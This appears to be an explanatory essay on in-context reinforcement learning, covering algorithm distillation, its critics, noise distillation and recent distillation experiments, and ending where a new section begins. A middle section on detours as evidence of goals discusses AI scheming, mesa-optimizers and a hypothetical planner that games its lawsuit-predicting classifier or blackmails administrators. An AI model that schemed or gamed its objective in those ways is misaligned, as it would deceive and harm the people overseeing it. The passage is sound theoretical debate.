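# In-context reinforcement learning: adapting to new tasks and obstacles without weight updates or explicit search

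## What is in-context reinforcement learning?

In-context reinforcement learning happens when a neural network improves at a task through trial, error and reward while its weights stay fixed. The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Ordinarily a network improves only when a training algorithm changes its weights. But some networks, mostly transformers (the architecture behind today's language models), also make better choices as they take in a growing record of their own recent actions and the results. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang et al., 2025) traces this line of work back to 2016 and credits the name to a 2023 paper on algorithm distillation, a method that trains a transformer on the recorded learning histories of other agents.

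In-context reinforcement learning is useful in practice because it is fast and takes little compute. It also bears on the debate over whether AI systems have goals of their own, because both sides cite how systems respond to obstacles.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward (a single number) and moves to a new state. An agent that cannot observe the whole state gets a partial view of it, called an observation.

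For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle cell of the westernmost column of a five-by-five grid, and its goal is the middle cell of the easternmost column, four steps due east. It can move north, south, east or west. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. It senses only its own cell and its reward. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or a step limit. When the same task is repeated, each attempt is also called a trial.

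A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing. It maps a state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. What a good policy earns is a high return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the straight walk east collects its one reward on the fourth move and has a return of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. An eight-step route to the same cell would have a return of $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under a given policy, so a cell near the goal has a higher value than a cell far away, and an agent that moves towards higher values will take short routes.

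There are two broad ways to arrive at a good policy. A model-free agent learns values, or the policy itself, straight from experience. The standard example is temporal-difference learning, which corrects the value of a state towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Suppose all values start at zero and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5. The first successful walk raises the value of the cell beside the goal to 0.5. The second raises the value of the cell before that one to 0.225, although the agent receives no reward there, and further trials raise the values of cells progressively closer to the start. A model-based agent instead first learns how the environment responds (which state follows which action, and with what reward) and then computes a policy from that model, often by looking ahead. Model-free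 methods tend to need a lot of experience, as Murphy notes, which is a serious drawback where experience is hard to collect.

### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

In most modern systems a neural network with weights $\theta$ represents the policy, and learning means changing $\theta$. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, set this beside the alternative:

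$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta; h), \quad a \sim \pi_{\theta_{\text{new}}}(\cdot \mid o) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad a \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid o, C)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the agent samples its action $a$ from the policy's probabilities. The left side shows in-weights learning. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the network performed on past experience $h$, the gradient gives the direction to move the weights to improve, and the training algorithm takes a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction. On the right side, the weights stay fixed, and the policy takes the context $C$ as a second input alongside the current observation $o$.

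A transformer computes its output from a sequence of items called tokens, using a mechanism called attention that lets each position draw on information from earlier ones. The sequence available to it is called its context, which has a maximum length. One run of the computation from input to output is called a forward pass. In a language model, the tokens are pieces of text. In a reinforcement learning agent, they can encode observations, actions and rewards. For example, one step might be recorded as the agent's current cell, the action "east" and a reward of 0, followed by the next step, and the sequence can continue from one trial into the next. Recurrent networks, an older design, also use past inputs, but they keep a running summary instead of the full record.

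Clearing an agent's context erases what it learned in context, but removing in-weights learning means restoring the old weights. Many systems fall between these two kinds of learning, and *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes five arrangements. Three leave the weights unchanged and use supplied context, recurrent state or retrieved past episodes. The fourth changes "fast weights" during deployment while the base network stays fixed, and the fifth keeps updated weights for later tasks. The two kinds of learning can also be combined. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), adding weight updates from a common reinforcement learning algorithm raised the mean score of language model agents under every in-context method tested.

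Moeini and colleagues count a network that responds to its context as doing in-context reinforcement learning only if its performance rises as information about the task accumulates, which they call in-context improvement. They therefore exclude the Decision Transformer, a well-known 2021 model that generates actions from recorded trajectories. Run and Ding propose a counterfactual test that pairs the same observation with two different contexts and checks whether the action probabilities shift in the direction those contexts imply. Even a large shift must also lead to more reward to pass.

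A network learns to pass such a test through meta-training, which is training across many related tasks. In the outer loop, a training algorithm sets the weights over thousands or millions of tasks, either by having the network imitate recorded actions or by reinforcing actions that earn reward. The inner loop is the learning that then happens within a single task. Moeini and colleagues report the hypothesis that the forward pass of such a network implements a reinforcement learning algorithm, and they define in-context reinforcement learning by that internal process. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the hypothesis as the only plausible explanation. Run and Ding define the phenomenon by behaviour and leave the mechanism open. Their definition is safer for a discussion of goals and planning, because people disagree about what the network computes.

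### Direct and amortized optimization

A second distinction cuts across this one, and it concerns when the work of finding a good answer gets done.

Direct optimization does the work when the problem arrives. In statistics the problem might be to describe what some data $x$ reveal about an unknown quantity $z$. A direct optimizer tries out candidate descriptions, each with its own settings $\lambda$, and keeps the one closest to the truth:

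$$\lambda^{*}_{\text{direct}} = \arg\min_{\lambda}\ \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z;\lambda)\ \|\ p(z \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is the candidate distribution, $p$ is the correct one, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are. Each new $x$ requires running the whole minimization again.

Amortized optimization does the expensive part beforehand. It starts from a dataset $D$ of problems paired with good solutions and fits a function $f_\phi$ that goes straight from one to the other:

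$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\lambda^{*})\sim D}\big[\,\mathcal{L}(\lambda^{*}, f_\phi(x))\,\big], \qquad \hat{\lambda}_{\text{amortized}} = f_{\phi^{*}}(x)$$

The minimization is now over $\phi$, the parameters of the function $f$, and happens only once. After that, solving a new problem takes one evaluation of $f$, so the initial computation is amortized over all later uses.

For an agent, direct optimization usually means search. The agent uses a model to predict where different courses of action lead, then picks the best. The number of possibilities grows quickly, from 256 sequences of four moves on the grid to 65,536 of eight, although a search that tracks which cells it has already reached needs only a small fraction of that computation. An amortized policy maps the current cell directly to "east" without searching. Given an accurate model and enough computing time,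 a direct optimizer can find a solution unlike any in its past experience, while an amortized policy is limited by how well its function generalizes beyond its training data.

Many systems mix the two. Murphy's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search uses the suggestions to limit how many moves it considers and the estimates to limit how far ahead it looks. Training then adjusts the network to match the search results more closely, so the network learns to do some of what previously required search. Planning can also happen at different times. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, which evaluates possible futures to choose the next action, from background planning, which uses a model to improve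 the agent when it is not interacting with the real environment, so that it works out consequences before it needs them for a decision.

The training method also doesn't determine which kind of computation a network learns. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had no explicit model of the game and its training was model-free, but the paper reports that plans still formed inside the network. It defines planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and being influenced by that evaluation when acting. This definition can be used to identify explicit search, or explicit planning, wherever it occurs.

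An in-context learner is only partly like a plain amortized policy. It learns its function during training and uses one forward pass per action, as such a policy does. But the function's input includes the agent's own recent successes and failures, so the same function can choose a different action after a series of failures.

### A wall in the grid

Suppose the agent completes ten trials on the open grid, walking four steps east each time. Before the eleventh, a wall blocks every cell in the middle column except the southernmost. The shortest route is now eight steps: two south, four east and two north. The agent isn't told about the change and finds out when it tries to move east from the second column and stays where it is.

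An agent with a fixed skill has learned to go east from every cell along the middle row. It takes one step, hits the wall, and keeps pushing until the trial ends, because its observation is the same after each push and so its response is too. If the policy is partly random, the agent may sometimes move south and even find the gap, but a successful trial doesn't make the next one more likely to succeed. If the agent could see the whole grid and had trained on thousands of walled grids, a purely reactive policy could respond to a gap at the bottom by going south on the first attempt, but hiding the wall from view rules this out.

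A planner keeps a map and searches it for a route. After the first bump, it marks the blocked cell, searches again, and follows the shortest route on the corrected map. It doesn't know how far the wall extends, so it may well try a neighbouring row and bump into the wall again. But each correction takes effect at the next search, and soon the southern gap is the best remaining way through on the map. The planner chooses the gap because it compares possible routes before it moves.

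For an in-context learner, each bump into the wall is added to the record: east from this cell, no movement, reward 0. The forward pass that produces the next action takes these entries as input, and the probability of "east" in that cell falls while other moves become likelier. The agent tries some of them. Eventually it gets through the gap and reaches the goal, perhaps by a clumsy route, and that success is added to the record too. Over the following trials, the route shortens towards eight steps. None of this requires the agent to compare imagined routes. Finding out whether any trained network works this way would take more careful experiments than a single wall.

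Run and Ding's counterfactual test would put the agent in the second column twice, once with ten clean trials in its context and once with the same ten trials plus three bumps. The fixed skill responds the same way both times. The in-context learner changes its response, but so does a planner that builds its map from experience, so the test cannot separate those two. The wall also illustrates a difficulty central to Run and Ding's survey. After the change, the ten successes are misleading evidence, and an agent that learns from its context has to give three recent bumps more weight than forty earlier successful steps.

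### Detours as evidence of goals

When a dog goes around a wall to reach its dinner, instead of stopping there as a rolling marble would, people take the detour as a sign that the dog wants the dinner. The same inference appears in discussions of AI, where it matters for arguments about scheming, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can later gain power for its own ends. These arguments depend on the system having goals in a fairly robust sense.

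Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals only categorizes patterns of behaviour. On this view, a system has learned many heuristics that different situations trigger, and an observer may find it convenient to sum them up as a goal. They argue against goal realism, which holds that a goal is a distinct thing inside the system that explains its behaviour. In the version they attack, the system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains.

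One of their arguments is that a system with a slot for any goal is inefficient. It has to carry information that is useless for its present goal and forgo the shortcuts that specialization allows, and training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts. As an example of a system that does contain an explicit objective, they imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many operation plans, scores each with a classifier that predicts malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They argue that with more plans to choose from, the planner will find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits. So a system can search for plans that satisfy an internal objective without coherently pursuing that objective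 in the world.

The second argument seems stronger to me. Evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they have a good deal of modular structure, so end-to-end training doesn't rule out a separable goal. Reductionism in general also doesn't require the version Belrose and Pope recommend, since one could reduce a goal to a mechanism inside the system rather than to its behaviour.

A realist will say that the detour in the grid changed the route but not the destination, and that a stored destination together with machinery for finding routes is a natural explanation. A reductionist will answer that training rewarded reaching the goal under many layouts, that the detour is one more product of that training, and that "it wants the eastern cell" is shorthand for the whole pattern. Actual behaviour is often less tidy than either explanation suggests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation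 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language model agent in grid worlds where a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the key still influenced the agent's behaviour, though it was now useless. Judged only by its success with the door, the agent would have seemed to pursue the goal more consistently than it did. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that neither watching behaviour nor probing a network's internals can measure goal-directedness objectively.

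Realism and reductionism disagree about what a goal is, while Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, asks how neatly a goal separates from the rest of a system's cognition. In clean goal-directedness, the goal is separate from a general capacity for working out how to achieve it. Messy goal-directedness emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires in which it is hard to say where the goals end and the skills begin. He treats the difference as a matter of degree and puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason their way through an unfamiliar task, but a bond trader who has absorbed the right rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons out every trade. Pressure to be quick in a narrow range of situations favours heuristics, while pressure to adapt across many situations favours explicit instrumental reasoning. Carlsmith notes that we want AI systems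 to cope with new obstacles as they arise, and that explicit reasoning is well suited to this while brittle heuristics are not.

That contrast includes only two candidates, the brittle heuristic and the explicit reasoner. If there are no others, an agent that deals with a truly new obstacle is probably reasoning about how to reach something, and the step from flexible behaviour to an internal goal seems fairly short. The in-context learner, as described on the grid, would be a third candidate. It uses what has happened since the task began, which a fixed skill does not, but it doesn't compare possible futures as a planner does. The question is whether anything really fits that description.

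## How does algorithm distillation work, and what does the transformer learn?

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) introduced algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer to imitate other agents while they are still learning. When placed in an unfamiliar task with its weights frozen, the transformer performed badly at first and then improved. That makes it a good candidate for the in-context learner of the walled grid. But the paper's tasks are so simple that a crude rule of thumb would also improve at them, and working out how much of the evidence that rule explains takes some care.

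### From learning histories to a frozen network

Algorithm distillation starts with ordinary reinforcement learning. The experimenters draw many tasks from one family, such as rooms that differ only in where the goal is, and train a separate source agent on each by updating its weights. They save each agent's observations, actions and rewards in order, from its first aimless episodes to its last competent ones. This record is called a learning history, and any learning algorithm can produce one. For the grid worlds, Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 histories from A3C, running 100 copies of the agent in parallel. For a 3D maze, they collected 4,000 from DQN, which learns the values of actions, running 16 copies.

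They then train a transformer on the histories. Each training example is a stretch of a single history, long enough to cover several episodes. At every step in the stretch, the network takes in what came before and assigns a probability to each possible action. The loss compares these probabilities with what the source agent actually did:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

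Here $n$ indexes the tasks and $t$ the steps, $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to the previous step, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $a_t$ is the source agent's action. If the network gave that action a probability of 0.25, the step adds 1.39 to the loss, while a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. The inputs include rewards, but the loss has no term for maximizing them. The network learns purely by imitation and never acts in an environment during training.

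To deploy the network, the experimenters freeze its weights, empty its context and give it a new task from the same family, with no demonstrations. As the network acts, each observation, action and reward is added to the context, and once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out. The experimenters record the return of each successive episode, averaged over five training runs with 20 test runs each, and check whether it rises.

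### Why imitating a learner might produce learning

An agent that is still learning tends to act slightly better in each episode than in the last, so a network that only copied the behaviour in its context would lag behind. To predict the agent's actions well, the network has to infer the agent's current skill from the context and predict slightly better behaviour. At deployment, the context contains the network's own attempts, so the same kind of prediction produces a slightly better attempt, which is then added to the context. Laskin and colleagues say that the network learns a policy improvement operator, a function that takes in the record of one policy and returns a better one.

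The training loss from ignoring the source agent's improvement can be very small. Suppose the agent's chance of making the right move rises from 0.50 to 0.52 between one episode and the next. A network that still predicts 0.50 has an extra expected loss of only 0.0008 per action. If the chance rises to 0.70 over the span of the network's context, the extra loss is 0.082, about a hundred times as large. So the context has to be long enough, or the source agent has to learn quickly enough, for the context to show a clear improvement.

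Laskin and colleagues tested the first of these by training networks with different context sizes. The networks began to show in-context improvement when the context was about one episode long, and they needed two to four episodes for near-optimal learning. (The paper's text says this test used a room with one goal, but the figure caption says it used a room with a key and a door.) They also made the learner faster by keeping only every tenth episode of each history.

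However, the loss doesn't necessarily force the network to model improvement, because any method that predicts the next action well will satisfy it. An update rule like the source agent's is only one such method, and which one the network learns depends on what the tasks allow.

### The experiments

Laskin and colleagues hid the goals so that no agent could solve the tasks just by observing them. In the three "Dark" environments, the agent sees only its own coordinates in the room.

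| Environment | What the agent must find | Reward | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | One cell in a 9×9 grid | 1 for every step on the cell | 20 |
| Dark Room (Hard) | One cell in a 17×17 grid | 1, once per episode | 20 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | A key, then a door, in a 9×9 grid | 1 for the key, 1 for the door | 50 |
| Watermaze | A platform in a 3D pool, from first-person images | 1 on reaching it | 50 |

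Laskin and colleagues compared the distilled network with three baselines. Expert distillation uses the same transformer and the same long context, but trains only on episodes from agents that have finished learning. RL² is an older method that trains a network, here a recurrent one, directly to earn reward over several episodes. They trained this network in the environments for a billion steps and treated its final performance as an approximate ceiling. The third baseline was the source algorithm, run from scratch on each test task.

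The network trained by algorithm distillation improved in all four environments. Its final performance matched that of RL² in the Dark environments and was within 13% of it in Watermaze. Expert distillation stayed flat or got worse in three of the four. It improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, which Laskin and colleagues attributed to random starting positions that sometimes placed the agent beside the key. Both kinds of distillation use the same architecture and context length, so a long memory is not enough, and the training data must also contain something that expert episodes lack.

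Dark Key-to-Door also tests generalization. Its 81 key cells and 81 door cells make 6,561 possible tasks, and the network trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. It came close to optimal on tasks that were mostly new to it. The number of training tasks mattered a great deal. Networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks showed no in-context learning on the test tasks, those trained on 37, 75 or 151 showed a little, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 did best.

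The distilled network also needed far less experience on each task than the source algorithm, although the source algorithm performed slightly better in the end. This is partly because A3C pools the experience of 100 copies, but each history records only one of them, so the recorded agent seems to improve on a hundredth of the experience. A network trained to imitate that history learns at the faster pace. Keeping only every tenth episode has a similar effect. In a test with a single copy of A3C, cutting each history from 2,000 episodes to 200 this way again produced a network that learned much faster than its source.

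The remaining experiment used a bandit, a row of slot machines (called arms) with unknown payoffs. It had ten arms and allowed 100 pulls. The source algorithm was UCB, which chooses the arm with the highest sum of average payoff and a bonus that shrinks as that arm gets more pulls. In training, the reward was under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time. At test, it was under even-numbered arms 95% of the time. The distilled network handled this reversal nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and expert distillation did not.

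The network therefore responds to the rewards in its context and hasn't just memorized which arms tend to be rewarding. This is partly because it was trained to imitate UCB, which has no preference between odd and even arms. UCB's histories show an agent that tries every arm, and a network that imitates them accurately does the same. RL² was trained to maximize reward on tasks where odd arms were nearly always the rewarding ones, so favouring them increased its reward during training.

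### A simpler explanation

Some readers concerned with AI risk took the paper as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that runs an optimization process with its own objective. One early critic was also shocked at first but, after looking more closely at the tasks, concluded that the result showed much less than it had seemed to.

In Dark Room, the tasks differ only in the position of the goal, which never moves during a test, so the agent has nothing left to learn about the task after the first reward. The critic proposed that the network follows a rule something like this: if the context contains a reward, go to the cell where it came, and otherwise wander like an agent that has only begun to learn. The network might also try another part of the room after a failed episode, or match its level of competence to that of the recent record. But even with these refinements, the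 rule doesn't estimate values or weigh exploration against exploitation, and it wouldn't help with a different kind of task.

The failure of expert distillation fits this account. Expert episodes all end at the goal, so a network trained on them gets no examples of what to do after a failure. The critic guessed that it keeps returning to a goal position familiar from training. The distilled network explores because its training data includes novice agents wandering, which it can imitate when it has no reward to guide it. The critic also said it would be strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer if a network trained only on Dark Room learned in context to do something very different, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes, but no experiment in the paper comes close to this.

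An agent that follows the rule walks straight to the goal and stays there, collecting a reward on each remaining step of the 20. On a 9×9 grid, the goal is on average 20/9 steps from the centre horizontally and 20/9 vertically, or about 4.4 steps in total. The average return is therefore 15.6 if the step of arrival doesn't count and about 16.5 if it does. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) gives 6.36 as 40% of the optimal return in a room of the same design, which puts the optimum at 15.9.

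So an agent following the rule earns about 16 out of 20, which is the most any agent can earn. Laskin and colleagues' curves rise towards the same maximum. We can't use their height to distinguish a reinforcement learning algorithm from the rule, because an agent has nothing more to learn once it has found the goal.

The early part of the curve could be more informative. An agent that remembers where it has already looked can cover the room quickly, although with 20 moves per episode it needs at least four episodes to visit the 80 cells around its starting point. An agent that wanders at random will take longer and vary more. Averaging hides much of this, because if each of 100 runs jumps from failure to success in a single episode, but at different times, the average rises smoothly and looks like gradual learning.

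### How far the other experiments answer the critic

Random wandering is an implausible explanation for success in the larger room, at least for distant goals. A corner of the 17×17 grid is 16 steps from the centre. An agent that picks among its five actions at random (four moves and standing still) would reach a given corner in fewer than one episode in 10,000, and the test lasted 1,000 episodes. If a network finds such goals reliably, its exploration must have some direction. The rule could explain this only with the critic's refinement, that the agent tries another part of the room after a failure.

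Dark Key-to-Door requires the agent to remember only one more place. The agent can go to where it got the first reward, then to where it got the second. Two random cells on the grid are 5.9 steps apart on average, so the trip from start to key to door takes about 12 steps on average and never more than 32. Episodes last 50 steps, so an agent that remembers both places will always earn the full return of 2. In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) read a return of about 1.81 from one of Laskin and colleagues' published curves, slightly less than the 2 that this strategy would earn.

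The test tasks are also less new than one might expect from 6,561 possible tasks, because most are new pairs of familiar cells. With 2,000 training tasks, a typical cell holds the key in about 25 of them and the door in another 25. The experiment does rule out replaying a remembered sequence of moves, because the agent starts each episode in a random cell and the network has to find its way from there. Watermaze shows the same thing in a harder setting, where the network has to recognize places by the coloured patterns on the walls and there are infinitely many possible goals. But the pool still has a single fixed platform, so the network only needs to return to it.

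In another test, Laskin and colleagues filled the context in advance with episodes from a source agent partway through its training, at levels from nearly random to nearly expert. The distilled network improved from each starting point until it was nearly optimal, and it did so faster when the supplied episodes were better. This doesn't fit the simplest form of the rule, under which a single reward anywhere in the context should raise the return to its maximum at once. It fits better with the version in which the network matches the competence of the recent episodes, because poor episodes would hold the network back at first.

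In this test, expert distillation improved slightly and then stayed at roughly the level of the episodes it had been given. It could evidently take some information about the goal from its context, which the critic's picture of a network that keeps returning to the same cell doesn't predict. But it couldn't find a goal when it started with an empty context.

The bandit task provides the best reply to the critic. A bandit has no places, so the equivalent rule is to repeat an arm that has just given a reward and switch to a random other arm after one that hasn't. This works well when rewards are certain but badly when they are noisy. For example, if the best of ten arms gives a reward 90% of the time and the other nine do so half the time, the rule in the long run spends only 36% of its pulls on the best arm and gets a reward on 64% of all pulls. UCB would settle on the best arm and approach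 90%. To match UCB when rewards are noisy, a network has to keep something like a running average for each arm.

A more recent experiment, in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026), used payoffs that were definitely noisy. Each arm had a mean payoff between 0 and 1, and individual payoffs varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. If two arms have means of 0.9 and 0.7, the worse one pays more about 32% of the time when each is pulled once, but its average is higher only about 7% of the time after ten pulls of each. The distilled transformers learned this bandit effectively from UCB's histories. A rule based on where the last reward came from couldn't achieve this, since nearly every pull pays something. So the critic seems right about the grid worlds, but wrong if the claim is that distillation can only teach such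 rules.

### What a short context does to an imitator

Ma and colleagues also derive what the loss teaches in the ideal case, and the derivation helps explain why the same method gives such different results in rooms and bandits. If training succeeds completely, the network's action probabilities match those of the source algorithm $\phi$ averaged over all the tasks $M$ that might have produced the context $x_t$:

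$$\pi_{\theta^*}(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P_\phi(M \mid x_t)\, P_\phi(a_t \mid x_t, M)$$

The first factor is the probability of each task given the context. The second is what the source agent would do in that task. Ma and colleagues describe this as posterior sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis about the task in proportion to its current probability and acting as if it were true.

The algebra is correct, but they don't discuss one special case. Suppose the context contains the source agent's entire history, and the source algorithm is a fixed rule that turns a history into an action, as UCB is. Then, given the history, the agent's next action doesn't depend on which task $M$ is the true one. The second factor comes out of the sum and the task probabilities add up to one, leaving $\phi$. So a perfect imitator that sees the full history has to compute the same function as the source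 algorithm.

In the grid worlds, the network receives only a few episodes from one copy of the agent, while A3C's weights reflect a long training run with 100 copies. The network therefore has to infer from a short excerpt which goal the agent had found and how far its training had got. Its predictions now depend mostly on inferring the task, which leads almost directly to the critic's rule. An excerpt with a reward most likely comes from an agent that has learned to go to the rewarded cell, while an excerpt without one probably comes from an agent early in training, when it still wanders.

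This may also explain why the network learns so much faster than its source algorithm. Suppose half of the training excerpts come from novices who reach the goal in 5% of episodes, and half from experts who reach it in 95%. Given only one successful episode, the odds are 19 to 1 that the agent was an expert, so the network will mostly predict expert moves. A real A3C agent that first reaches the goal by chance is still a novice, and it will need many more episodes before it gets there reliably. But the network's expert moves lead to another success, which enters the context and makes it even more likely that the agent is an expert. The network may therefore learn very quickly without ever having modelled A3C's updates.

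### Learning histories without a learner

If this is right, it shouldn't matter much whether the source agents really learn. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues tested something close to that. In noise distillation, they take an agent that already knows where the goal is and make it act at random with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and otherwise follow its policy. They lower $\varepsilon$ steadily from 1, where every action is random, to 0. The record looks like that of an agent that gradually learns the task, but the agent improves only because $\varepsilon$ falls on a fixed schedule, regardless of any reward it has received.

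A transformer trained on these fake histories still learned in context, finding unseen goals in Dark Room, Dark Key-to-Door and Watermaze. In Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door, where Zisman and colleagues made the comparison, it did as well as a transformer trained on the histories of real learners. Algorithm distillation is meant to pass on a learning algorithm, but the fake histories contained none, so the network's trial and error must have had another source. The formula above suggests that the source is uncertainty about the goal. The corrupted agent's actions depend on where the goal is, which the network isn't told, so the best prediction of those actions is spread over all the places where the goal might still be. An agent that acts on such predictions will look like it is exploring.

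The same paper shows that the network can outperform the best behaviour in its training data. When the experimenters stopped lowering $\varepsilon$ early, the best behaviour in the Dark Room data earned 6.36 per episode, but the trained network earned 14.08, about 89% of the optimum. The network also exceeded the best return in the data in Dark Key-to-Door (1.74 compared with 1.0) and Watermaze (0.92 compared with 0.52).

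An imitator can achieve such gains by removing the noise from the agent's actions. With five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the agent makes its intended move 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that picks the most likely action will make the intended move every time. Still, the data has to show every part of the task. In Dark Key-to-Door, when the source policy earned only 15% of the maximum, the network learned to fetch the key but not to find the door, probably because the data contained too few examples of the agent reaching the door.

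The speed at which the noise faded also mattered. With the amount of data held constant, performance in Dark Key-to-Door peaked when the noise faded over 2,000 episodes. It was worse at 200, probably because the histories contained too little exploration, and also worse at 4,000 and 10,000, where improvement within a single context becomes hard to detect. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic on faint pressure.

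### Looking up the past and remembering more of it

A second modification hints at the mechanism involved. An induction head is a pattern of attention, common in trained transformers, that finds an earlier place in the context resembling the present one and draws on what followed it. Transformers normally have to learn this pattern during training, which can be slow and unreliable. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues built it in by adding a layer that attends only to places where the preceding items exactly match the current ones, for example where the agent was in the same cell.

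In Dark Room, finding good training settings took more than 400 trials for the standard network and about 20 for the modified one. In Dark Key-to-Door, the modified network came close to optimal performance after training on 100 tasks, while the standard network failed with the same data. When the experimenters scrambled the matches in a 3D version of Dark Room, the modified network's score fell from around 0.7 to 0.51, close to the 0.52 of a network without the extra layer, so the benefit comes from the lookup itself.

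Zisman and colleagues also report a 27-fold reduction in data, from 204.8 million steps to 7.5 million. This comparison is less controlled because their source agents used a different learning algorithm and produced much shorter histories.

If a built-in lookup helps this much, finding the right past moment is probably a large part of what an ordinary distilled transformer has to learn. This fits the critic's proposed rule, a lookup followed by a walk. But a learner that keeps a value for every state also has to connect the present state with earlier visits to it, so the finding is consistent with both explanations. The finding is also limited, because neither network could generalize from only ten training goals.

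In September 2026 Ma and colleagues introduced recurrent algorithm distillation, which reduces the computation needed to use a long record of experience. A second transformer condenses older experience into a small set of vectors, and the policy uses these together with the most recent steps. In Dark Room, it keeps at most 25 recent steps and 15 vectors, while the standard version keeps 80 steps. The recurrent version outperformed the standard one in both grid worlds and generally matched or beat it on simulated robot tasks such as reaching and pushing. It needed 19% as much computation per action as the standard version in Dark Room, 42% in Dark Key-to-Door and 7% on the robot tasks, but its training was slower and less stable.

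Their most revealing test interrupted the noisy bandit halfway. After 50 pulls, the agent went through a run of irrelevant steps with no reward, then had 50 more pulls on the same arms. A standard network with a short context lost its earlier experience during the interruption and began exploring from scratch. This is direct evidence that the learning was in the context, since nothing else about the network had changed. A standard network with a long context handled a delay of 50 steps, the length it had trained on, but did much worse at 100 and 200. The recurrent version matched UCB even at those lengths.

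Fifteen vectors are enough for Dark Room partly because little from several episodes of wandering is worth keeping, apart from where the goal is and perhaps where it isn't.

### When the whole history is in view

The special case in Ma and colleagues' formula implies that a network with the source agent's entire history should have to reproduce the algorithm itself. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) came close to this case in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, where they distilled three algorithms whose internal workings they could calculate exactly: UCB on a four-armed bandit, a Bayesian planner that decides which sources of information to consult before it answers a question, and Q-learning. Q-learning is a form of temporal-difference learning that keeps a table with a value for every action in every state. The Q-learning tasks were random worlds with five states and three actions, and the training histories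 had at most 16 steps, so each whole history fitted into the context.

The distilled networks chose actions with almost the same probabilities as their teachers. Wu and colleagues measured the difference with total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of action probabilities are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. The average distance was 0.009 for UCB, 0.018 for the planner and 0.016 for Q-learning. Untrained networks scored between 0.41 and 0.76.

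These random worlds have no single place to return to, and an action can be valuable solely because of where it leads. To imitate Q-learning this closely, a network's output must depend on much of what the table contains. Wu and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to estimate a given quantity from a network's internal activity. They recovered the table from the Q-learning network with an error of about 1% of the table's normal spread. They could also predict how the decoded table would change after one more step of experience. When they shuffled the feedback between histories, the error rose to about the level of guessing.

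The network reproduces the choices of the planner, an algorithm that compares possible futures, but it could do so through a learned shortcut that doesn't compare them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't identify a unique internal algorithm. A probe can also detect a quantity that the network represents but doesn't use the way the source algorithm does.

These tasks are also tiny, with 15 table entries and 16 steps of experience, and the imitation weakens on longer histories. Doubling the length of the Q-learning histories raised the distance from true Q-learning from 0.016 to 0.067. An untrained network scored 0.49 on the same test, so the distilled one was still following Q-learning fairly closely. But Q-learning applies the same update at step 32 as at step 16, so a network that had learned exactly that update should have stayed as close on the longer histories.

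## How well do agents trained across many tasks adapt to new ones?

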